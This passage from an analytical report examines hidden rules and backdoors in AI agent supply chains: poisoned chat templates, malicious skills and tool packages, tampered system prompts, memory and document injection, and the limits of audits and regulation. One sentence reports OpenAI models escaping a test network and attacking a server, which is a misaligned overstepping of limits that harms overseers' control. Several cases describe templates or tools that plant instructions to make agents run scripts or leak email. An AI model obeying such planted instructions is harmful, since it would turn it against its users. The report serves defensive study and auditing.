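| C | Someone has verified a malicious item in public use, or a real system was compromised | Malicious skills in public registries |
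| D | Someone asserts a capability or motive without a reproducible observation | A claim that a company would want to plant a backdoor |

The grades describe how close the evidence is to a real attack, not the quality of the measurement. A grade A experiment may therefore have thousands of trials while a grade C case rests on one file.

Each grade applies to a single step of an attack, and grades for separate steps don't combine. Suppose investigators confirm that a tampered chat template was on a public hub and, separately, that a company's purchasing assistant placed orders nobody approved. Both findings are grade C, but they don't show that a template has ever caused an unapproved order. The whole chain is grade C only if one real case passed through every step and investigators have enough evidence to tell whether the model, the context, the harness or ordinary code was responsible.

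Matsuoka reviewed evidence up to 5 August 2026 and found no public record of the full attack he analyses, in which a hidden rule causes destruction across many agents. He also found no forensic confirmation of a backdoor in the weights of a released model. He chose his sources to illustrate the steps of an attack, not to cover everything published, so other cases may exist. The closest later case is probably a set of malicious chat templates from November 2026. Nobody has confirmed that they caused large-scale damage.

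### Scans of model hubs

The largest published figures count alerts, so they don't measure how many models were malicious. According to The Next Web (2026), the security company Protect AI had examined more than four million models on Hugging Face and recorded about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 (roughly 1.3%) of them.

Many of the confirmed cases are ordinary malware. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) describes a copy of an OpenAI release that had more than 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it. Its loading script installed a program that steals information. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a supposed language model with no real weights, only a small file that gave an attacker remote control of the computer. Hugging Face's scanners had either passed it or not finished checking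 it. This model may be one of the four malicious models reported in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026), a study on detecting malicious behaviour while a model runs.

Scans of chat templates come closer to looking for hidden rules. Hodgkinson scanned the metadata of about 156,000 GGUF models, narrowed it to roughly 50 templates worth reading, and judged none of them malicious. The scan downloaded only the first 20 MB or so of each file, which is enough to read the template but would miss anything hidden at the end.

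*Canary* covers 185,000 models and lists 24 dangerous templates. Twenty contain code that could take over a computer, and four change the model's output under certain conditions. The report is anonymous and undated, and its claim of zero false positives is self-assessed. One of the four conditional templates is in a repository whose name begins with "test", so it may be an experiment. Researchers have also uploaded altered templates to test the hub's scanners, so a scan can find a working hidden rule where there is no attack.

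### The template incidents of July, August and November 2026

The July incident involved a different kind of template. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that a malicious dataset ran code on one of the company's servers, partly through a template in the dataset's configuration. According to Elastic's summary of the company's later timeline, the intruder first read files on the server, then used the template to run code. Matsuoka attributes the intrusion to OpenAI's models, which had found a way out of the test network while taking a cyber-security test with reduced safeguards.

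Nobody had altered a chat template in the incident, and Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models. Matsuoka cites it as "adjacent" evidence for hidden rules in model metadata, but the evidence is weak because the attacker used a template to attack a server rather than to instruct a model.

The August report, *Drive-By Agent Hijacking* (Itach and Luz, 2026), does concern a chat template. Itach and Luz examined NVIDIA's NemoClaw, which can set up an agent with a model running on the user's own computer. They found that a web page could reach the model server without a password and rewrite the template. Adding a system prompt to the model didn't work because the agent's own prompt replaced it. An instruction in the template survived because the template processes whatever prompt the agent sends.

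This was a demonstration, and the instruction applied to every conversation. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* says there were no reports of real attacks when the flaw became public, and eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* says NVIDIA has since patched it. The demonstration would probably count as grade B. The model could have been clean when downloaded, so neither a scan of the public hub nor a check at installation would have found the change, but a later checksum comparison would.

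By November, attackers were using altered templates. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, covering 572,184 chat templates. The five malicious models came from two accounts.

One account had published three identical models whose template contains a conditional rule much like the ones Fogel and colleagues built. When the user's message contains a very common way of starting a question, the template adds a fake system instruction for any agent that can run commands to download and run a script. Nobody has recovered that script, so its purpose is unknown.

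The other account's two models had a remote-control program attached after the weights, in a part of the file that model-running software ignores. The template made each model begin every answer with a command that would start the malware if the user ran it. The attacker uploaded both models with clean templates and changed the templates days later, so people who downloaded the files before the change have the malware but not the template that produces the command.

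Antivirus and Pickle scanners did not flag the malicious files. KIberblick points out that Hugging Face's virus scan covers only files under 2 GB, and many model files are larger. KIberblick also found one of the malicious files in Ollama's model library, with a matching checksum.

The more than 2,400 "victims" in the headline of Düzgün's report are downloads, and nobody knows how many computers were infected. The malware itself is strong evidence for a grade C. For the three models aimed at agents, the evidence confirms that a public file contained a hostile rule, but not that the rule affected anyone who used the file.

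Düzgün also released a tool that removes such templates and attached programs but leaves the weights unchanged, so a hidden rule trained into the weights would remain in the cleaned file.

### Tool registries and the postmark-mcp package

*A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) extracted about 31,000 tools from the source code of servers in four registries and flagged 18 servers for suspicious tool metadata. The researchers read the metadata and found that most of these servers were demonstrations, including one built to teach people about vulnerabilities. The metadata of five others included instructions for the model to call other tools, apparently because their developers hadn't realised this was risky.

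The scan couldn't cover servers whose code had been deleted or that the software couldn't read, and source code doesn't show what a remote server actually runs. *Same Name, Different Server* looks for changes between versions. Unlike most scans of this kind, it has people label a sample of its detections and corrects its totals for the errors they find.

Automated scanners can also miss most attacks. For *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025), researchers generated 120 malicious servers of 12 kinds. Invariant Labs' scanner flagged four of them, all with poisoned descriptions. The scanner had to start each server to scan it, so hostile start-up code would run before the scan finished.

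In the best-known real case, the security company Koi reported in September 2025 that postmark-mcp, a package that lets agents send email, had begun copying every message to an outside address. Earlier versions had worked normally. The new version added the copying in its code, so a check of the tool descriptions would have missed it, but comparing the code of the two versions would have exposed it.

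### Malicious skills

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, went further than most scans by running the suspicious items:

1. In January 2026 they collected 98,380 skills from two registries.
2. A search for known patterns, helped by an AI model, flagged 4,287.
3. They ran each flagged skill several times in an isolated container with fake passwords, for at most 60 seconds. Of these skills, 762 did something suspicious, such as contacting an undocumented address.
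4. Two researchers reviewed all 762 and confirmed 157 as malicious, about 0.16% of the original collection.

A skill counted as malicious only if it did at least one of six things, such as stealing credentials or manipulating the agent, and its code looked deliberate. One example was a calculator that also gave an attacker remote control of the user's computer.

A single actor had published 54.1% of the confirmed skills, so the number of independent attackers is much smaller than 157. The registries removed every skill that Liu and colleagues reported. These removals add little to the team's own review, because a registry may well remove anything a security team complains about, although Liu and colleagues treat them as independent confirmation.

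The other 94,093 skills were never run. Even when a skill was run in the container, a rule that waited for a particular date would probably have stayed inactive. A skill that recommended vendor X could have passed every stage, since it would not steal anything or contact anyone.

*Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) examined 134,934 skills and found 82 that hid an attack behind a useful function, but people reviewed only a sample of the flagged skills. Many of the other flagged skills were not disguised and openly used words such as "stealer".

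*Technical Report* (2026) confirmed by hand 76 malicious skills in ClawHub, a skill marketplace. The researchers didn't have time to review every alert, and they counted republished copies separately. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a Cisco figure of more than 800 malicious skills in ClawHub, roughly 20% of the registry. The two counts may be compatible if they cover different dates and use different standards of proof. The 20% figure can't be applied to skills in general.

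Liu and colleagues cite one scan that rated 10.7% of skills as critical and another that called 26.1% potentially risky. *Context Matters* (2026) treats scanner results only as alerts because no reliable list of malicious skills exists to check them against, and different scanners can classify the same skill differently.

Missing skills also distort the results. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), which looked for vulnerabilities rather than malice, excluded 17.3% of the skills it first found because their repositories had been deleted. If platforms delete malicious skills more often than harmless ones, the remaining collection looks safer than the marketplace was. Scans also go out of date quickly. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) cites counts showing that one marketplace grew from 15,082 to 73,193 listings in a month. The paper's sample of 6,309 skills left out the most popular skills and those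 that hardly anyone used.

### System prompts and agent settings

In May 2025, users of the social network X noticed that xAI's assistant Grok was raising claims about "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts. xAI said that someone had changed the assistant's system prompt without authorisation so that it would give a particular response on a political topic. The company didn't publicly identify the person or explain the motive. The change might have lasted much longer if Grok had given the same response only to questions about South Africa, because users would have had less reason to notice it.

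Two months later, an attacker used a poorly restricted access token to add a destructive instruction to an official release of Amazon's coding assistant, Q Developer. Matsuoka reports that the instruction targeted local files and cloud resources. A syntax error stopped it from running, and Amazon revoked the token and released a clean version. Grade C applies to the distribution of the instruction, since nothing was deleted.

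In May 2026, malware known as Mini Shai-Hulud spread through about 323 software packages and changed the settings of coding agents so that its credential-stealing program ran again when a user started a session or opened a project folder. Replacing the model or clearing the conversation would not have removed the malware. The changed settings ran ordinary code and didn't instruct the model, so this case shows that attackers use agent settings to make malware persist, but not that they use them to store hidden instructions.

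### Documents and memory

The real-world evidence for triggers in documents is weaker. EchoLeak combined an external email, an assistant that could retrieve private information, and an outgoing connection. Matsuoka rates it B because it affected a real service but has no known attacks on customers.

He grades the memory attacks in his review A because researchers carried them out in controlled experiments. Pulipaka and colleagues' tests on ChatGPT, Claude and Kimi would probably get a B, because those were live products. Memory attacks are also hard to notice from outside, because no public scan can search users' private memories. The operator of the purchasing assistant might still find a note that favours vendor X.

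### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive terms

A result published by the security company CrowdStrike in November 2025 is the closest thing to a reported hidden rule in a released model's weights. CrowdStrike ran the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 outside DeepSeek's app and asked it to write code. About 19% of the answers had serious security flaws. When the request also mentioned a topic that is politically sensitive in China, the rate was sometimes higher, for example about 27% when the code was for an industrial system in Tibet.

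The topic had no bearing on how to write the code, so this is conditional behaviour that a user wouldn't expect. CrowdStrike suggested that it might be an unintended side effect of training the model to follow Chinese political rules, and didn't conclude that anyone had planted it. This case fits grade B, and "natural Trojans" from the TrojAI programme show that such links can form by accident.

CrowdStrike found the difference by comparing many answers to prompts with and without the sensitive terms. A single flawed program could not have shown this difference, because the model also wrote flawed code when the prompt didn't contain those terms.

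### Why most confirmed cases are in text and code

The cases differ in whether they needed a trigger, whether anyone acted deliberately, and whether examining the weights would have helped:

| Case | Needed a trigger? | Deliberate? | Would examining the weights have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's system prompt | Apparently not | Unauthorised change, motive unknown | No |
| Amazon Q extension | None reported | Yes | No |
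| postmark-mcp | No, it copied every email | Almost certainly | No |
| Malicious skills | Varies | Yes, in the reviewers' judgement | No |
| NemoClaw template | No | Researchers' demonstration | No |
| November templates aimed at agents | Yes, a common phrase | Almost certainly | No |
| November templates aimed at users | No | Yes | No, although the malware was in the same file |
| EchoLeak | An email that the assistant retrieved | No known attack | No |
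| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes, sensitive topics | Not established | Running the model alone revealed it |

This table may undercount attacks on weights because they are harder to confirm. Investigators can confirm a malicious skill or template by reading it, but to confirm a backdoor in the weights, they would have to find an input that activates it, rule out an accident of training, and ideally trace the data or edit that caused it. CrowdStrike completed only the first of these steps.

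Alarms about models are also much harder to resolve than alarms about skills. Liu and colleagues had 762 skills to read. The detectors that Zeng and colleagues tested had a false-alarm rate of 9.7%, so they would flag about 97,000 of a million clean models, and each alarm would need an investigation that may have no clear end.

Finding nothing in a small sample says little about a whole hub. If someone scans n randomly chosen models, the scanner catches a share d of backdoors, and nothing turns up, then the highest prevalence that remains plausible at the usual 95% level is roughly

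```
π_max ≈ 3 / (n · d)
```

If a scan of n models finds no backdoors, the 95% upper limit on the share of models that have one, π, comes from setting (1 − π·d)ⁿ equal to 5%, where d is the share of backdoors the scanner catches. With 1,000 models and a scanner that catches 90% of backdoors, the limit is about 0.33%. On a hub with 3.27 million models, as many as 10,900 could still have a backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues' published results cover only 60 models, while Düzgün could check the templates across the whole hub.

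The record also depends on who looks for attacks. Many reports come from organisations that make security tools, and they tend to find what those tools detect. Most of the scans look for stolen passwords, malware or hostile instructions. A rule that quietly favours one supplier doesn't fit most of these categories, wherever it is stored.

Backdoors in weights may still be rare, because adding a few lines to a template is easier than training a model, and ordinary malware is more reliable than a learned rule. Microsoft reports that it hasn't seen attackers use Lazarus. This is consistent with such backdoors being rare, but it would be stronger evidence if many people were comparing public models with their originals.

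## Who is able to inspect each part

Düzgün could check the chat templates of every public model on Hugging Face because anyone can download them. A company's system prompts, documents and customer memories are private, so an auditor needs permission to read them. Whose permission the auditor needs for the rest of the system depends on whether the company rents its model or runs its own copy.

### Access to a hosted closed model

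Suppose the company behind the purchasing assistant rents a closed model. It runs the harness on its own computers, sends each request to a hosting provider's server and never receives the weights. The table shows what each party can usually see and change, though contracts can widen or narrow this:

| Part | Model developer | Hosting provider | Application operator | Tool supplier | Outside auditor | End user |
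|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Sees and changes | Stores and runs | None | None | If the developer agrees | None |
| Chat template | Sees and changes | Stores and runs | Usually none | None | If the developer agrees | None |
| System prompt | None | Receives it and can add text | Sees and changes its own text | None | If the operator agrees | None, unless published |
| Retrieval corpus | None | Receives retrieved passages | Sees and changes | None | If the operator agrees | Passages the assistant shows |
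| Tool definitions | None | Receives them | Sees, and can pin or remove | Sees and changes | If the operator agrees | Sometimes, on an approval screen |
| Code of a remote tool | None | None | None | Sees and changes | If the supplier agrees | None |
| Agent memory | None | Receives retrieved notes | Sees and changes | None | If the operator agrees | Often their own notes |
| Permissions | None | None | Sees and changes | Sets limits inside its own tool | If the operator agrees | Approves some actions |

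A developer that also hosts the model, as OpenAI does for Codex, has the access in both of the first two columns.

No single party can inspect every part. The host receives the full context of each request, so it could find a sentence about a particular vendor, but it can't know whether the operator put the sentence there on purpose. It also can't see a planted document until a search returns it. The operator knows what the prompt should contain but can't compute a checksum for the weights or scan them for triggers. An outside auditor needs separate agreements with the developer, the operator and the supplier of each remote tool.

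### Access to a downloaded open-weight model

If the company instead downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own computers, the hosting provider is the hub that distributes the file:

| Part | Model developer | Hub | Application operator | Tool supplier | Outside auditor | End user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and chat template | Changes its own release but not other people's copies | Can scan or remove the public file | Sees and changes its copy | None | Public file freely, the operator's copy if the operator agrees | Public file, if they know which model it is |
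| System prompt | None | None | Sees and changes | None | If the operator agrees | None, unless published |
| Retrieval corpus | None | None | Sees and changes | None | If the operator agrees | Passages the assistant shows |
| Tool definitions | None | None | Sees, and can pin or remove | Sees and changes | If the operator agrees | Sometimes, on an approval screen |
| Code of a remote tool | None | None | None | Sees and changes | If the supplier agrees | None |
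| Agent memory | None | None | Sees and changes | None | If the operator agrees | Often their own notes |
| Permissions | None | None | Sees and changes | Sets limits inside its own tool | If the operator agrees | Approves some actions |

An operator that runs a model with public weights can inspect everything except the code of remote tools and, usually, the developer's training data. An outside auditor can study the public weights without asking anyone, but the operator may be running a compressed copy downloaded from a different account. The auditor therefore needs at least the checksum of the operator's file to know whether the results apply to it.

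### The argument that black-box access is insufficient

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes two kinds of access besides black-box and white-box. Grey-box access gives auditors some internal information, such as the probabilities of the words a model might produce. Outside-the-box access covers information about the system's development and deployment, such as source code, training data, deployment details and internal test results. The paper's definition of white-box access also includes gradients, which show how small changes would affect the output, and the ability to fine-tune the model.

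Some researchers argue that black-box auditors can't try every possible input, so they have to guess which ones matter, and that typical test sets therefore miss problems such as backdoors. These auditors also can't study a system's components separately, so they may not be able to tell whether a behaviour comes from the model or from a filter around it. A developer who knows the test questions can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault.

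With white-box access, auditors can use gradients to search for harmful inputs, alter activations directly, or fine-tune the model to bring out dormant behaviour. Casper and colleagues add that a weak audit can be worse than none if it gives regulators and the public unjustified confidence. When they wrote, every publicly known outside audit of a leading closed model had been black-box.

Most audits of language models still examine only inputs and outputs, according to Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*. They tested models on four simulated decisions, including credit scoring and college admissions. They changed how strongly the model's activations represented gender or another protected attribute, rather than changing words such as "he" and "she" in the input. This often revealed substantial bias where input tests had found little or none.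 In AuditBench, however, white-box tools often failed to help. Casper and colleagues show which methods each kind of access makes possible, but an auditor may still use those methods badly.

For hidden rules, the distinction between white-box and outside-the-box access matters most. White-box access to a model doesn't include an operator's prompts, retrieval corpus or memory. Casper and colleagues' scheme puts these under deployment details, which are part of outside-the-box access, and for a rented model the developer may not have them. An auditor could examine every weight and activation at the developer's offices and still miss a sentence about vendor X in the purchasing company's system prompt. Cyberey and colleagues' procedure starts by finding out where and how people will use the model, and only the operator can fully answer that.

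*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit needs at least black-box access, though some need more. Black-box access works with any kind of model, avoids some of the risks of deeper access and shows how the system behaves in practice. This is a strong argument for testing the finished assistant, where a test can set off a rule whichever part of the system contains it.

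### Security, trade secrets and controlled access

Developers worry that auditors could leak model weights or trade secrets, which could help people misuse the model. Casper and colleagues acknowledge these risks but suggest that developers also have less admirable reasons for limiting access, because an audit can expose poor performance or create legal liability. When Google lobbied on the draft EU AI Act in 2021, it argued that there would always be better ways to verify a system than access to its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

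They describe several ways to give auditors deep access without handing over the weights:

- **Remote analysis.** Auditors run white-box methods through an interface on the developer's servers and can't copy the weights. Designing such an interface is difficult, since some apparently harmless outputs would let an auditor reconstruct the weights.
- **A mock model.** Auditors get complete access to a mock model and mock data, write their tests on those, and submit the tests to run on the real ones.
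- **A secure room.** Auditors work at the developer's premises. The International Atomic Energy Agency already inspects nuclear sites in person, with more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries.
- **Legal duties.** Contracts and professional rules can require confidentiality and forbid conflicts of interest, as they do for financial auditors.

With a mock model, the auditor has to trust that the developer ran the tests on the version customers use. A secure room reduces this problem but costs more. An operator could use similar arrangements to protect its documents and customers' stored memories, for example by letting an auditor search the records on site and take away only counts.

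### What EU law covers

The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for "high-risk" AI systems. The rules for models have applied since August 2025. The European Commission's powers to request information, obtain access to models and order recalls started a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Amendments in July 2026 delayed many other parts of the Act, but National Law Review notes that they did not delay the provisions on general-purpose models.

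Developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025). Its safety chapter applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", not to AI systems. However, signatories recognise that their risk assessments should consider the system's architecture and other software that may include the model, as far as they can reasonably foresee these.

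The code gives some outside auditors much of what Casper and colleagues asked for. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises its terms. Independent evaluators should receive adequate access, which can include activations, gradients and the model versions with the fewest safety measures. They should also get the system prompt, relevant training data, enough time and computing resources. But these evaluations concern systemic risks, which probably don't include a preference for one accounting package.

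The developer must also describe how it intends the model to behave and include the system prompt in that description. GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* points out that one model can run with many system prompts, so it is unclear which ones the developer must provide. GovAI proposes checking for the prompts of all the developer's own systems that use the model. That would cover the developer's chat assistant but not the purchasing company's.

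The rules for high-risk systems cover more of the supply chain. Article 25(4) of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to make a written agreement with any third party that supplies a model, tool, service or component for it. The agreement must specify the necessary information, capabilities and technical access, among other things, according to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 25*. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) explains that this is meant to let the provider meet its own legal duties. The requirement therefore helps the company that builds the system but gives no access to end users or independent auditors.

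Many of these duties don't apply yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the July amendments delayed the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. These systems include AI used in employment, education and credit assessment. The purchasing assistant probably isn't in this category, so the company can inspect a supplier's model or tool only as far as its contract allows.

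### US guidance and component inventories

US federal guidance for agents covers more of the system than the EU's code for models, but it is voluntary. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. It treats an agent as one or more models plus the software that gives them tools. It recommends giving agents only the access they need, restricting their network connections, finding places where unwanted behaviour could persist, and working with outside auditors.

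The guidance focuses on "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take. According to a footnote, actions caused by prompt injection or an intentionally backdoored model count as instructed, so they aren't treated as the primary cause of such an incident. If someone planted the vendor X rule deliberately, the resulting purchases would fall outside this definition. They might still be an ordinary cyber-security incident, and many of the same controls would help.

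NIST's other work on agents is at an earlier stage and doesn't give auditors a right to inspect anything. In January 2026, NIST asked for public comments on agent security (Federal Register, 2026). In February, it launched a standards initiative that covers how agents identify themselves and work together securely (SiliconANGLE, *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production*, 2026). In November, it published a draft list of attacks on agents and ways to reduce their effects, with comments open until 18 December (NIST, 2026).

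Component inventories could at least tell an auditor what there is to inspect. A software bill of materials is a list of the components in a piece of software. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) has proposed minimum contents for an AI version, again without making them mandatory. Its elements cover the placements unevenly:

| Placement | What the G7 inventory would record |
|---|---|
| Weights | Producer, version, earlier models it derives from, and a hash of the weights or model file |
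| Chat template | No separate element, though a hash of the whole model file would cover a template inside it |
| System prompt | No separate element |
| Retrieval corpus | Databases in the system, and flows of data between components |
| Tools | Software tools and the interfaces of outside services, but no separate element for their descriptions |
| Agent memory | No separate element, though an operator could list it as a database |

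The person who writes the inventory should mark a model's hash as unknown if they don't have the file. The operator of a hosted closed model would have to do this unless the developer supplied the hash, and even then the operator couldn't check it. The working group also says an inventory isn't enough by itself and has to be connected to tools such as vulnerability scanners.

Some inventory requirements are binding. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) explains that US law requires a software inventory for many medical devices with cyber-security risks. In January 2026, however, the White House budget office stopped requiring security self-attestations for federal software purchases and left agencies to judge the risks. The Australian Cyber Security Centre notes that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of digital products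 to include an inventory in their technical documentation. These inventories were designed to list software components, so one could be complete and accurate without containing any prompt text.

### What published tests included

A published audit is useful to an operator only if it states which parts of the system were running. Under the EU code, developers should test models in ways that match their expected use, for example with suitable tools and surrounding software. The Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' practices with this requirement, using models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1.

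These evaluations look for dangerous abilities, such as skill at cyber attacks, so testers add tools to see what the model can do at its best. Searching for hidden rules instead requires the tools, prompts and documents that an operator uses. A developer's cyber-security test wouldn't include the purchasing company's catalogue search.

Three outside tests mentioned earlier included very different amounts of the system:

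| Test | What the testers ran | Prompts | Tools and memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike on DeepSeek-R1 | The released model, outside DeepSeek's app | The testers' coding requests | Not those of the app |
| Unit 42 on Amazon Bedrock Agents | A test assistant on a commercial platform | The platform's defaults | Web reading and memory on, the filter for prompt attacks off |
| Pulipaka and colleagues on ChatGPT, Claude and Kimi | Live products | The companies' own | Memory on |

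CrowdStrike's test could reveal behaviour in the model itself but not a rule in the app's system prompt. Unit 42 controlled its own assistant, so it could trace the attack from the web page to the stored summary. The tests on live products were closest to what users experience, but outsiders can't inspect everything such a product adds to the context. None of the three covered an assistant that another company had customised with its own documents and tools.

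Anthropic's exercise with the three sabotaging models took place before any deployment, so no customer's documents or memories could have been present. A clean result from such an audit wouldn't apply to what customers added later, though this doesn't make the exercise's result wrong. Casper and colleagues similarly conclude that readers can't properly interpret an audit unless the auditors disclose their access and methods.

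### Published system prompts

Anthropic and xAI have both published system prompts for their chat assistants. xAI did so after the unauthorised change to Grok's prompt. Anyone can read these prompts and look for suspicious instructions. But readers can't confirm that the servers use exactly the published text, or that the company hasn't changed it since.

The model may also receive more than the published text. The harness, the host and the chat template can each add their own text, as OpenAI's server does for Codex.

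GovAI suggests comparing the prompts that developers provide with versions outsiders have extracted from the running product. Large inconsistencies would suggest that the official prompt isn't in use. Small ones are harder to interpret, because people usually extract a prompt by getting the model to repeat it, and the model may leave out or invent a few words. The vendor X rule is only one sentence, so it could easily be among the small differences.

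What a model developer publishes also doesn't cover the companies that build on its model. Such a company could publish its own prompt, but it might worry about competitors copying it. It could instead show an auditor the prompt and complete logs of some requests, and the auditor could check whether they match.

### Divided responsibility and changes after an audit

*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) divides the companies involved into those that provide a foundation model, fine-tune it, integrate it into a product or deploy it. CERRE warns that real supply chains are often more complex and change faster than the Act's fixed roles suggest. The purchasing company might fill three of these roles and still depend on a tool supplier that knows nothing about the model.

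A hidden rule can pass every inspection if each company checks only its own part. In Hollinsworth and colleagues' Bird Labs experiment, the hidden preference depends on both the altered model and an ordinary-looking customer label in the system prompt. A model supplier, an operator and a tool supplier could each honestly report finding nothing wrong with their own part while the assistant steered enterprise customers towards Bird Labs.

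Supervision can also be divided. Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that the EU's AI Office supervises systems built on general-purpose models when the same provider develops the model and the system. If the purchasing company uses another company's model, the AI Office would be responsible for the model, but a national authority would usually be responsible for the assistant. Neither would necessarily test the two together.

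Even a complete audit applies only to the versions the auditor examined. Tool suppliers may release new versions at any time, and a retrieval corpus or agent memory may change every day. Checksums can reveal later changes to prompts, tool definitions and local model files, but for a rented model the operator has only the version name the host reports. The operator can repeat a fixed set of questions to check for changes in the model, but those questions may not contain the trigger.

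Contracts could require suppliers to announce changes. Morgan Lewis advises companies with higher-risk uses to consider whether their contracts require prompt updates to the inventory when a model, dataset or component changes. The operator would still need to ask about changes to tool descriptions and to any instructions the host adds, because the G7 inventory has no specific entry for either.

EU law can also exempt high-risk systems that were on the market before the new deadline, but a significant design change after that date can end the exemption, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Adding one sentence to a tool description might not count as a significant change, although that sentence could contain the entire vendor X rule.
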